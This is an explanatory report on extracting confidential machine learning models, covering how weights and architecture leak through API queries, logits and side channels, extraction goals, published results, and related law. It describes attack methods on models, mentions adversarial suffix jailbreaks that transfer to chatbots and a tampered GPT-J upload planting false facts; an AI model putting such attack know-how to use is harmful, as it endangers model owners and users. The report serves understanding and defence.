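# Extracting confidential AI models: what counts as recovering their weights and architecture

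## What is there to steal in a machine learning model?

Model extraction means recovering a machine learning model's structure, or the numbers inside it, when the owner keeps these secret. The extractor usually starts by sending the model inputs and reading its outputs, which the owner openly allows. Researchers also call this model stealing, although the owner still has the model afterwards.

A machine learning model is a function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label or half a sentence into a guess at the next word. A training procedure produces the function by adjusting a large collection of numbers over many examples until the outputs are good enough, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. Some models are very simple, such as a single weighted sum or a tree of yes-or-no questions. The most expensive ones to make are neural networks, whose structure is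 fairly straightforward.

### One neuron, then a hundred thousand weights

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then puts every sum through a fixed non-linear function, the activation function. One weighted sum together with its activation is a neuron. The multipliers in the sum are the neuron's weights, and the constant it adds at the end is its bias. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others alone:

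ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the sum is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 2 + 1 = 0.5, which is positive, so the ReLU outputs 0.5. If the second input rises to 4, the sum becomes 1.5 − 4 + 1 = −1.5 and the ReLU outputs 0. With the first input fixed at 3, the sum reaches 0 when the second input is 2.5, and the output stays at 0 for any larger value. A graph of the output against the second input therefore slopes down to 0 at 2.5 and is flat after that, with a kink where the two parts meet.

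The ReLU's kink matters because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so a stack of layers with no activation functions could do no more than one layer. With ReLUs between the layers, the network is piecewise linear. Its output consists of flat facets that meet along creases, and the weights and biases determine where the creases run.

Each neuron in a layer does this same calculation with its own weights and bias. In matrix form, the layer computes Ax + b, where x is the list of incoming numbers, A is a table with one row of weights per neuron, and b is the list of biases. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) describes such networks by their layer sizes, so "784-128-1" means 784 inputs (the number of pixels in a 28 by 28 image), one layer of 128 neurons and a single output. This network has 784 × 128 + 128 × 1 = 100,480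 weights, which the paper gives as its parameter count, leaving out the 129 biases. It is small by commercial standards. LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, has about 65 billion parameters.

These networks are called fully connected because every neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Other designs restrict the connections. A convolutional layer, common in image models, slides one small set of weights, say 3 by 3, across the whole image, so it needs far fewer weights. Language models mostly use a more elaborate design, the transformer, but much of its computation still consists of weighted sums and activation functions.

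### Four separate secrets

An owner can hold back four things, and it is possible to hold back some and publish others.

The *architecture* of a model is the type and number of its layers, their widths, and the activation functions. For a fully connected ReLU network, "784-128-1" specifies the complete architecture. The *parameters* are the weights and biases learned in training. Together, the architecture and parameters determine what the model computes for every input. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses "model" to mean this pair.

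*Hyperparameters* are the settings that the owner chose for the training run. One example is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Another is the regularization coefficient, which commonly sets how heavily training penalises large weights. The trained model runs without them, but finding good values can mean training many models and discarding most of them, so companies tend to regard these values as know-how. The term is sometimes used more loosely. Carlini et al., for example, count whether a network contains convolutions as a hyperparameter, although it is part of the architecture by the definitions above.

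The fourth secret is the *training data*, the examples themselves. The model runs without these too, although the weights can retain traces of them.

Anyone with a model's architecture and parameters can run it. Someone with only the architecture, hyperparameters and training data would have to pay the full cost of training a model, and its parameters would be different because training involves chance, for instance in the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. An owner could therefore publish the architecture, hyperparameters and data without giving away the parameters.

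Companies differ in what they withhold. The owner of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for download, along with the architecture, since the parameters are useless without it. The data and hyperparameters may still stay private. By contrast, OpenAI declined to describe GPT-4's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method in its technical report, which is quoted in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024). Google also withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2 in its paper on the model. Neither company published the weights.

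### How a language model scores the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words that average about four characters, according to Google Cloud. Its vocabulary of tokens is fixed, with 32,000 for the LLaMA models and roughly 100,000 for GPT-4. Given some text, the model scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, set out the steps. The body of the network, usually a transformer, turns the text into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W that has one row per token. The result is one raw score per token, and these raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities p:

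pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Every probability comes out positive and they add up to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, "mat", "sofa" and "roof", and the text so far is "The cat sat on the". Let the hidden vector be (1, 2), and let the rows of W be (0, 1) for "mat", (1, 0) for "sofa" and (2, −1) for "roof". Multiplying W by the hidden vector gives logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

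If you add 3 to every logit, making them 5, 4 and 3, the probabilities do not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Converting logits to probabilities therefore loses only their common offset. Most commercial interfaces that return scores return the logarithms of the probabilities, or log probabilities. In the example these are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the original logits minus 2.41.

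In real models the hidden vector is much longer than two numbers but still much shorter than the vocabulary. The LLaMA models use hidden vectors of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. In the smallest of them, W has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model's 7 billion parameters.

### Levels of access

How much of this does an outsider get to see? Jagielski and colleagues order the possibilities by what comes back from one query. At the bottom is the hard label, the top class with no score attached. The next levels add a score for that class, then scores for the top few classes, then scores for all of them, and finally the logits. Above all of these is possession of the weights. For the sentence about the cat, the main levels look like this:

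| Access | What the outsider sees |
|---|---|
| Hard label | mat |
| Top scores (best two) | mat 0.665, sofa 0.245 |
| All probabilities | mat 0.665, sofa 0.245, roof 0.090 |
| Logits | mat 2, sofa 1, roof 0 |
| Weights | the six numbers in W and every other parameter |

The steps differ in how much they reveal. Moving from all probabilities to logits adds a single number per answer, as the arithmetic above shows. Moving from a hard label to any score adds a lot, because a score shifts a little when the input shifts a little, while a label stays the same until it flips. Weights are different in kind, since anyone who has them can run the model on any input and read every intermediate value without querying the provider. For a language model, the returned text may not even contain the top choice, because providers often draw the next token at random according to the probabilities.

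As of 2024, Carlini, Paleka and their co-authors knew of no production language model whose interface returned the complete list of logits. Finlayson and his co-authors suggest this is because a list of 100,000 numbers per token is large and expensive to send, and add that providers may also want to prevent abuse.

It is, or was, more common for a company to return scores for only the few most likely tokens. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) offered log probabilities for up to five candidate tokens at each position. The current reference page, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, raises the maximum to 20 but warns that support differs between models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells customers to remove the request for log probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so their customers get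 text without scores. Google may have moved the same way. Dong (2025), *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives in Google's Gemini interface. In a later forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a developer reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return none, while the older 2.5 Flash still does. That is one user's experience, and Google may have an explanation.

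*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports an experiment with probes, small classifiers that try to predict a fact from a model's internal or output numbers. With only the 20 highest logits and as few as 100 examples, the probes did better than chance at predicting attributes of the input that the query had not asked about. Better than chance is a weak standard, and the leak concerns the input, so it gives no direct evidence about the weights. It does suggest that a provider who shows only the top 20 logits hides less than one might expect.

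### Selling the answers and keeping the model

Query access is the ability to send inputs to a model and see its outputs without seeing inside it. It usually comes through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program call the owner's servers, with the customer paying by use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a customer could collect answers to a million queries for $6,000 if each used 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens, including any reasoning tokens. The lowest usage tier allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute, so this would take a little over three hours.

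An API can also let the customer adjust how likely the model is to pick a given token. OpenAI's reference describes a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100 that the caller can add to a chosen token's logit before the model samples, for example to ban a word.

Owners have some reason to think that answering queries doesn't give their model away. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes how the weights stay on the owner's servers while users only send inputs and receive outputs. A reply of a few hundred tokens also looks tiny next to billions of parameters. Owners want to keep their models secret for commercial reasons and, they say, for safety. Some companies even ship the model itself inside a phone or an app, scrambled in the hope that nobody will extract it.

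In their 2020 paper, Carlini and colleagues point out that even cryptographers who design ways to run a model without revealing it often assume that its predictions leak little and that recovering the function from its outputs is hard. The paper compares models with ciphers. Cryptographers spent decades learning to build ciphers whose keys stay secret even from someone who can choose as many messages as they like and see each one encrypted. Engineers build neural networks to be accurate, without trying to keep the parameters secret from a customer who can ask many questions, so any resistance to extraction would be luck. The comparison doesn't settle whether a particular model leaks, which depends on its size, its design and the level of access, but it puts the burden of proof on the owner.

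An outsider can try to recover a closed model's weights or architecture in three ways. They can infer them from the model's answers to queries. They can observe side channels, meaning the running time, power use, emissions or memory traffic of a computation, which usually requires some proximity to the machine. Or they can take the file that holds the weights, by breaking into the owner's systems or with an insider's help. People often confuse these with cloning, also called distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs to behave similarly. Zhao and colleagues, for example, define an extraction attack as one that aims to replicate a model's functionality, and a good clone meets that definition even if its maker learns none of the original's weights.

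## Why is the confidential model the case to protect?

Someone who takes a model's weights, whether from its answers, from side channels or as a file, gets something that the owner was withholding. If the owner wasn't withholding it, there was nothing to take. The argument goes like this:

1. Extracting a model means learning something about its architecture or parameters that the owner keeps secret.
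2. This does harm only if somebody loses by the disclosure, either the owner or people whom the secrecy protected.
3. When an owner publishes the weights, anyone can download them, complete and exact.
4. Recovering published weights through queries therefore gains the extractor nothing and costs the owner nothing. The models to protect against extraction are the confidential ones.

This report starts with a confidential model because researchers define extraction as an attack on confidentiality. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes cloud providers that train large models on proprietary data and want to keep the architecture and parameters confidential. The catalogue lists extraction under "privacy", although no person's privacy need be at stake. It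 explains that the field uses the word both for attacks on a model's confidentiality and for attacks that expose its training data. Its glossary defines a privacy compromise as unauthorized access to "restricted or proprietary information", and weights that anyone may download are not restricted. Jagielski and colleagues also describe extraction as an attack on the confidentiality of a model that runs on a remote service.

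The premise about harm matters because extracting a confidential model doesn't always do much harm. A student's homework network is confidential until she shows it to somebody, but nobody loses much if a classmate reconstructs it.

An extractor gains little from attacking a published model, because downloading it takes far less effort. A model with 65 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 130 gigabytes and downloads in about 17 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. Carlini and colleagues needed about three million queries to recover the 784-128-1 network described earlier, which has roughly 100,000 weights, even though they already knew its architecture.

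Researchers nevertheless run extraction methods on models whose weights they already have, to test the methods. Carlini and colleagues, for example, report the largest gap between any recovered weight and its true value, which they could measure only because they had the true weights.

### Theft

Jagielski and colleagues name two motives for extraction, theft and reconnaissance. Thieves want the model for its economic value, without paying the design and training costs that its owner paid.

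Secrecy protects, among other things, the money spent on training. Jagielski and colleagues cite a Google model with 340 million parameters that took $61,000 worth of hardware per training run, far less than the budgets of today's largest models. They add that searching for a good architecture and good training settings often costs more than the final run, and that collecting the data is also expensive. An owner typically recovers these costs by charging for answers. A thief with the weights pays only for the computers to run them, and can use the model privately or undercut the owner's price. Jagielski and colleagues describe someone with a large pile of unlabelled data who wants the model's labels without querying the owner's service for each one.

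A thief could instead download a published model, so a confidential model is worth stealing only for its advantage over the best free one. For general-purpose language models, that advantage may not last long. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in May 2026 NIST's AI evaluators put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. In July they found the open-weight GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If the gap stays that size, a thief who takes a year to extract a frontier model will end up with something no better than a free download.

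This reasoning doesn't apply to specialised models. A bank's fraud detector, trained on its own customers' transactions, has no public equivalent and could stay valuable for years. A thief also doesn't always need the real weights, since a good enough clone might make just as much money. That raises separate questions about what counts as extraction.

### Reconnaissance

Reconnaissance means extracting a model to make later attacks on it, or on the people in its training data, more effective. An attack is "black-box" if the attacker knows little or nothing about the system beyond its responses to queries, and "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of it. Extraction can give a black-box attacker something close to white-box knowledge.

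Suppose a spam filter adds 2 points if a message contains "prize", adds 1.5 for "transfer", subtracts 1 for "invoice", and blocks anything above 3. A message containing "prize" and "transfer" scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. A spammer who knows the weights can add "invoice", which lowers the score to 2.5, and the message goes through. Without the weights, the spammer has to send many variants and see which ones arrive.

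Someone who has a neural network's weights can calculate how its output would respond to a small change in each pixel of an image, then shift every pixel slightly in the most damaging direction. The result, called an adversarial example, can look unchanged to a person and still make the model give a wrong answer. An attacker without the weights can build a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it, and hope they also fool the original. Jagielski and colleagues point out that more of these examples work on the original when the substitute closely matches it, including its mistakes. An attacker who copies a model to find ways to fool it therefore wants a faithful copy, while someone who only wants to use the stolen model may be satisfied with an accurate one.

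Other attacks aim at the training data. According to Carlini and colleagues, someone with full access to a face-recognition model can reconstruct identifiable images of people it learned to recognise, and someone with full access to a language model can recover sensitive training text, such as credit card numbers. These attacks can also harm people other than the model's owner, who may never have heard of the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe model extraction as often a step toward such attacks, so preventing it also hinders the attacks that would follow.

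Now suppose that the spam filter is an open-weight model. The spammer downloads it, reads the weights and adds "invoice". The attack works just as well and needs no reconnaissance, because the owner has already published the weights. Open-weight models are, if anything, more exposed than closed ones to evasion and to attacks on their training data. Blocking suspicious queries would not reduce that exposure, because it comes from publication.

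A public model can also help someone attack a closed one. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight language models to tune near-gibberish strings until the models answered harmful requests, and found that many of the same strings worked on commercial chatbots. The attack did not require extracting the closed models.

### Trade-secret law

Trade-secret law makes a similar distinction. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The European Union's Directive 2016/943 sets nearly the same test. An owner who posts the weights for download has no secret left to protect under either law. A company that keeps them on its own servers, limits which employees can copy them and binds those employees by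 contract has a good case for protection.

Both laws also treat reverse engineering as lawful in principle. The US Act defines "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. The Directive lets people observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or that they lawfully possess, unless a valid legal duty forbids it.

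Sending queries to a closed model and working out its weights looks a lot like testing a product, so trade-secret law might protect the owner from a burglar or a disloyal employee but do little about a clever customer. Owners try to close this gap by contract. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers to reverse engineer its models. It is unsettled whether breaking such a term makes the extraction itself "improper". A customer who pays only for a model's answers is also in a different position from someone who owns the product being examined, such as a lock.

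A US appeals court considered a similar question in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), which concerned a database of insurance quotes. Anyone could get individual quotes free from a public website, but the court held that using a bot to collect a huge number of them could still be improper. A court might treat a neural network's weights differently, but someone planning to extract them with three million queries probably can't count on the reverse-engineering exception.

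The owner's legal protection may also depend in part on extraction being hard. If it ever became easy to work out a model's weights from its answers, a defendant could argue that the weights were "readily ascertainable" and had never qualified as a trade secret.

### Export controls on weights

For a while, American export rules explicitly distinguished confidential weights from published ones. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", where "dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military purposes.

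According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, and exporting their weights to any country would have required a licence. The architecture and accompanying code were not necessarily covered. Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the threshold could therefore rise. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer be controlled.

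The floating threshold is based on the same reasoning as the thief's choice between stealing and downloading. Stopping a foreign military from getting a closed model does little good if it can download a stronger one. However, the number of training operations is a crude measure of a model's strength, since a well-trained smaller model can beat a badly trained larger one.

The Bureau never enforced the control. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a replacement rule, released on 16 November 2026 and due to take effect on publication three days later, which removes the control on weights. According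 to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), the rescission mostly formalises the existing position. The new rule concentrates on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres that sell computing power to Chinese companies. The 2025 rule is therefore evidence of how one group of officials thought about weights, but not of how well such a control would work.

In between, the Commerce Department went much further with one company. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could access the company's Mythos and Fable models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the requirement covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from other users at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone. The department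 exempted some "trusted partners" on 26 June and, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, lifted the restrictions altogether four days later. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* adds that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity.

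The letter startled lawyers because it treated answering queries as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau had advised that using software remotely was not an export as long as no technology or source code was transferred. Officials reportedly worried that users could bypass the safeguards and have the models find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Users can do that without learning any of the weights, so the letter restricted use of the models and had little to do with extraction.

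Anthropic could switch the models off because they were closed and customers reached them through its servers. GLM-5.2 could not have been shut down by letter, because its Chinese developer, Z.ai, released it that month for anyone to download and run.

### What can still go wrong with a public model

People can still wrong an owner who has published a model's weights, for example by breaking the licence. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, but Meta's Llama licences require a company with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. A company that ignored this requirement would wrong Meta without learning anything that Meta had hidden.

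Tampering is a danger mainly to users. Vassilev and colleagues warn that applications often build on models trained or fine-tuned by third parties, some of whom may have planted malicious behaviour in them. In 2023 Mithril Security, a French company, demonstrated how easily this could happen. It edited GPT-J, an open-weight language model, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded the altered version to a public repository under a name one letter short of the real developer's. People who downloaded it would have had the wrong weights, which is a failure of integrity.

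People can also falsely claim credit for a model whose weights are free to download. In 2024 a small team that included Stanford students released an image-and-text model called Llama3-V as their own work. Other developers noticed that it closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a public model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, and the students apologised.

The remedies also differ from those for extraction. A published checksum, a short code computed from the file, lets users verify that they have the developer's version, and a licence can be enforced in court. Limiting queries doesn't help with either, because nobody needed queries to get the weights. Mixed cases, such as a private fine-tune of a public model or a leak of confidential weights, are harder because you have to ask which parts are still secret.

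### Isn't secrecy a poor defence?

Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures the whole system apart from the key. On this view, a spam filter that works only while nobody has seen its weights doesn't really work, because someone will eventually get hold of them, and until then secrecy stops outside researchers from finding the flaws. Vassilev and colleagues give the objection some support by warning that motivated attackers with enough resources can get round defences against extraction, such as limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones.

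The objection mostly fails when the concern is theft, because the weights are themselves the valuable thing, not a secret kept to protect something else. Kerckhoffs also allowed one secret, the key, and the weights correspond to the key in the comparison with ciphers that Carlini and colleagues draw. Keeping the weights secret while describing the architecture openly would be good practice by his standard.

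Model weights are harder to replace than a cryptographic key, though. A user whose key leaks can make a new one in a fraction of a second, but an owner whose weights leak has to train another model at great expense. The new model would probably share many of the old one's weaknesses, because adversarial examples often work across separately trained models.

The objection is largely right about reconnaissance, because secrecy does little more than delay an attacker. An owner should test the model as if the attacker already had the weights, and Vassilev and colleagues give this kind of testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks. The owner can give the weights to outside testers under contract instead of publishing them.

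Secrecy matters more for models that could help people do serious harm. A provider who keeps the weights can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, without the provider knowing. An owner can also release a closed model later, but cannot take back published weights.

Protecting closed weights achieves very little if an open-weight model can already do the dangerous thing, because an attacker will use that model instead. NIST evaluators estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by six to eight months. By that estimate, keeping a frontier language model closed would hold back its general abilities for months rather than years.

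## What counts as extracting a model?

People use "extraction" both for building a chatbot that sounds a bit like another and for recovering weights that match the original to eight decimal places. A model's owner has to distinguish the two to know whether a secret has leaked.

### Four goals

Jagielski and colleagues rank an extractor's possible goals by how closely the copy must match the victim model. We write O for the victim and Ô for the copy, so O(x) is the victim's answer to an input x.

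*Exact extraction* is the strictest goal. The copy must have the victim's architecture and the same value for every parameter. If θ stands for the victim's parameters and θ̂ for the copy's, this means:

θ̂ = θ

*Functionally equivalent extraction* drops the requirement about the inside of the model and keeps the one about its answers:

Ô(x) = O(x) for every x in X

Here X is the set of all inputs the model accepts. A 28 by 28 image with 256 shades of grey can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, and nearly all of them look like random noise. The copy has to give the same output as the victim on those as well as on recognisable digits.

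*Fidelity extraction* asks the copy to agree with the victim as often as possible on the inputs that the extractor cares about. The extractor tries to maximise

Pr [ S(Ô(x), O(x)) ] for x from D

where D is a distribution, which says what inputs turn up and how often, and S compares two answers. Jagielski and colleagues set S to 1 when both models pick the same top class and to 0 otherwise, so fidelity is the share of inputs that get the same label from both.

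*Task accuracy extraction* aims for correct answers, whatever the victim says. If y is the correct answer to x, the extractor tries to maximise

Pr [ top class of Ô(x) = y ]

This formula does not include the victim O, so the copy does not need to reproduce O's mistakes. That makes this the easiest of the goals, and the copy may even outperform O.

Suppose a spam filter judges 90 out of 100 test messages correctly. A copy that reproduces all 100 verdicts has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A copy that gets 95 messages right has a fidelity of 95% if the filter makes the same five mistakes, but 85% if the copy is wrong only where the filter is right. A copy that gets every message right has a fidelity of 90%. A copy therefore can't have both perfect fidelity and perfect accuracy unless the filter is perfect.

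A fidelity figure also means little until you know D. A copy that agrees with the filter on ordinary messages is useful to someone who wants free labels, but it may agree much less often on the slightly doctored messages that matter to someone who plans to fool the filter. A functionally equivalent copy avoids this problem because its fidelity is 100% for any D and S.

### Two sets of weights, one behaviour

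Exact extraction is on the list mainly as a reference point. Jagielski and colleagues call it "purely a strawman", because no number of queries can achieve it for a ReLU network. A network with one input and one neuron is enough to see why:

3·ReLU(2x − 4) = 6·ReLU(x − 2)

A network with an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −4 and an outgoing weight of 3 computes 3·ReLU(2x − 4). Another, with 1, −2 and 6 instead, computes 6·ReLU(x − 2). Doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output, so the two networks give the same output for every x. For example, both give 18 at x = 5 and 0 at x = 1. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell which network is running.

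This works for any positive multiplier but not for negative ones. Flipping all the signs gives −3·ReLU(−2x + 4), which is 0 at x = 5 and −6 at x = 1. So the answers determine the sign of a neuron's weights but not their scale.

The order of the neurons in a layer is also arbitrary, because the next layer adds up their outputs and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The owner of the 784-128-1 network from earlier could arrange its 128 hidden neurons in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways without changing its output, and could also rescale each neuron separately. The network has 100,609 parameters including biases, but 128 of them only set these arbitrary scales.

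Networks with different architectures can also compute the same function. For example, if a network's inputs never exceed 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 10) on an input x always outputs 0, so adding it makes a layer wider without changing the network's outputs. An owner could also insert an extra layer without changing the outputs, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

Networks that produce the same outputs form an equivalence class, and Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an extractor who sees only outputs can at best identify the class. When researchers call recovery from queries "exact", they therefore mean exact up to changes like these. The extractor loses almost nothing, because any member of the class works as well as the original. Jagielski and colleagues built adversarial examples on the small networks they had recovered, and all of them also fooled the originals.

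The size of the class depends on the level of access. The spam filter in the previous section gave 2 points for "prize", 1.5 for "transfer" and −1 for "invoice", and blocked anything above 3. A filter with weights of 1, 1 and −1 and a limit of 1.5 blocks exactly the same messages, so a spammer who sees only the verdicts can't tell the two apart. If the spammer also sees the scores, sending a message that contains only "prize" reveals that its weight is 2.

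Different weights can also produce the same probabilities in a language model. In the example about the cat, the hidden vector was (1, 2), so adding (1, 1) to every row of the matrix W raises every logit by 3 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A customer can tell the two matrices apart from the full logits but not from the probabilities alone.

Jagielski's team claimed that exact extraction is impossible for many classes of neural networks when the extractor sees only inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe this a bit too broadly when they report that the team showed exact extraction of machine learning models "to be impossible". If a model is a plain weighted sum with visible scores, only one set of weights fits, and anyone can find it by setting each input to 1 in turn and the others to 0. Someone who steals a copy of the weight file also gets every exact weight, including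 those of useless neurons.

### How near is near enough?

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so even an excellent method returns weights that are slightly off. Carlini and colleagues therefore relaxed functional equivalence to allow for small errors. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ for x from S

The tolerance ε is the largest allowed gap between answers, and δ is the share of inputs on which the gap may exceed ε. When both are zero, the definition reduces to functional equivalence on S.

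Their other measure, max|θ − θ̂|, is the largest gap between any true parameter and its recovered value. You have to undo the reordering and rescaling before computing it. If you compared the two one-neuron networks above number by number, the largest gap would be 3, between the outgoing weights of 3 and 6. After rescaling one network to match the other, the gap is 0. Carlini's team paired up the neurons with a matching algorithm and then found one scale for each.

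The table gives their results for two networks, converted from powers of two. The "2019 method" is the earlier one by Jagielski's team, which Carlini and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Network and method | Queries | ε with δ = 10⁻⁹ | ε with δ = 0 | Largest parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1, 2019 method | 1.2 million | 28 | 34 | 0.29 |
| 784-128-1, 2020 method | 3.0 million | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
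| 80-40-20-1, 2020 method | 370,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² |

The 100% agreement between copies and victims that Jagielski's team reported in 2019 is compatible with the table's errors of 28 or more, because the networks were different and the two figures measure different things. The 2019 figure counts matching labels on ordinary test images, while the table measures the size of the gap on inputs that may look nothing like those images. A copy can do well on the label test even if its weights are noticeably wrong.

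For the column with δ = 10⁻⁹, Carlini and colleagues ran both networks on a billion random inputs and took the largest gap between their outputs. A billion trials only show with 95% confidence that larger gaps occur on fewer than about three inputs in a billion, so the stated δ is slightly optimistic. Sampling can't settle the case δ = 0, because the worst input might not have been tried. For that column they calculated how far the errors in the weights could grow through the network. For small networks they could also find the worst case with an optimisation program that has a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU, but the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

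The paper describes S in one place as all inputs with values between 0 and 1, and in another as a ball whose radius equals the number of inputs. For the 784-input network, the ball extends much further from any real image than the first set does, so the "worst case" could be quite different depending on which definition the paper used.

The team also found networks that agreed with their copies to within about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ on a billion random inputs, although the attempt to line up the weights failed. They suspect that reordering and rescaling are not the only ways to change a network without changing its behaviour. For example, if x comes out of an earlier ReLU, it is never negative, so ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(2x + 1) and ReLU(0.5x + 2) + ReLU(2.5x) both equal 3x + 2. No reordering or rescaling turns one pair into the other. It is only a guess that this happened in their networks, but the example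 shows that networks can behave identically without having the same weights.

### Why insist on the weights?

Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attacker can tell its output from random noise, even without learning anything about the key. Carlini and colleagues say this standard is of no interest for model extraction, where only "total breaks" count, meaning attacks that reveal at least some of the model's actual parameters.

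A spam filter's answers aren't random. Anyone who knows what spam looks like can predict most of them without contacting the filter, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that the predictor has learned the owner's secret.

Even perfect prediction might not be enough to count as extracting a model. The spam filter looks for three words, so there are only eight kinds of message. A spammer can try all eight and record the verdicts in a table. The table is functionally equivalent to the filter, in that it gives the same verdict on every message. But it contains no weights, and the spammer still doesn't know whether "prize" counts for 2 points or 1.

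Recovering a model's weights is different from cloning its behavior, though a good enough clone may be just as useful to a thief and do as much harm. An attacker with the weights can determine how the model behaves on every input, including those nobody has tried, whereas a clone isn't guaranteed to match it. The owner also needs to know what has leaked, and a clone leaves the architecture and weights as confidential as before.

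For ReLU networks, the two standards, matching a model's outputs and recovering its weights, converge as the match gets tighter. A copy with a crease in the wrong place gives wrong outputs nearby, so one that matches to eight decimal places on every input must have nearly all the creases in the right places. This determines most of the weights, apart from changes that don't affect the outputs. Training a copy on the original model's outputs hardly ever gets that close.

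### Recovering one part

Carlini's standard counts recovering "some of" the parameters, so an attack can succeed without recovering the whole model. Recovering a part is extraction if the owner kept that part secret and the extractor works out its actual value. Learning that GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens doesn't qualify, because OpenAI publishes the tokenizer.

The share of parameters recovered is a more useful figure than the number of layers, because layers can differ greatly in size. The first layer of the 784-128-1 network holds 100,352 of its 100,480 weights, so an extractor who has it is nearly finished. The last layer of the smallest LLaMA model holds about 2% of the parameters. It turns a hidden vector into scores for the next word, but producing that vector takes the other 98% of the model.

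A model's width or layer count is a single number and contains no weights, but it reveals something about the design, and a full set of layer sizes reveals the parameter count. Learning these numbers can also be the first step of a larger attack. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, so if the owner hides it, the attacker must find it out first.

Some attacks on a model's architecture produce only a likely answer. Zhao and colleagues' survey of extraction attacks on all kinds of models describes one that uses a "meta-model". The attacker trains the meta-model on many networks of known design to predict a network's design from its answers to a set of queries, then applies it to the victim model. Because the prediction can be wrong, I'd call it evidence about the architecture, and recovery only if the attacker can confirm it.

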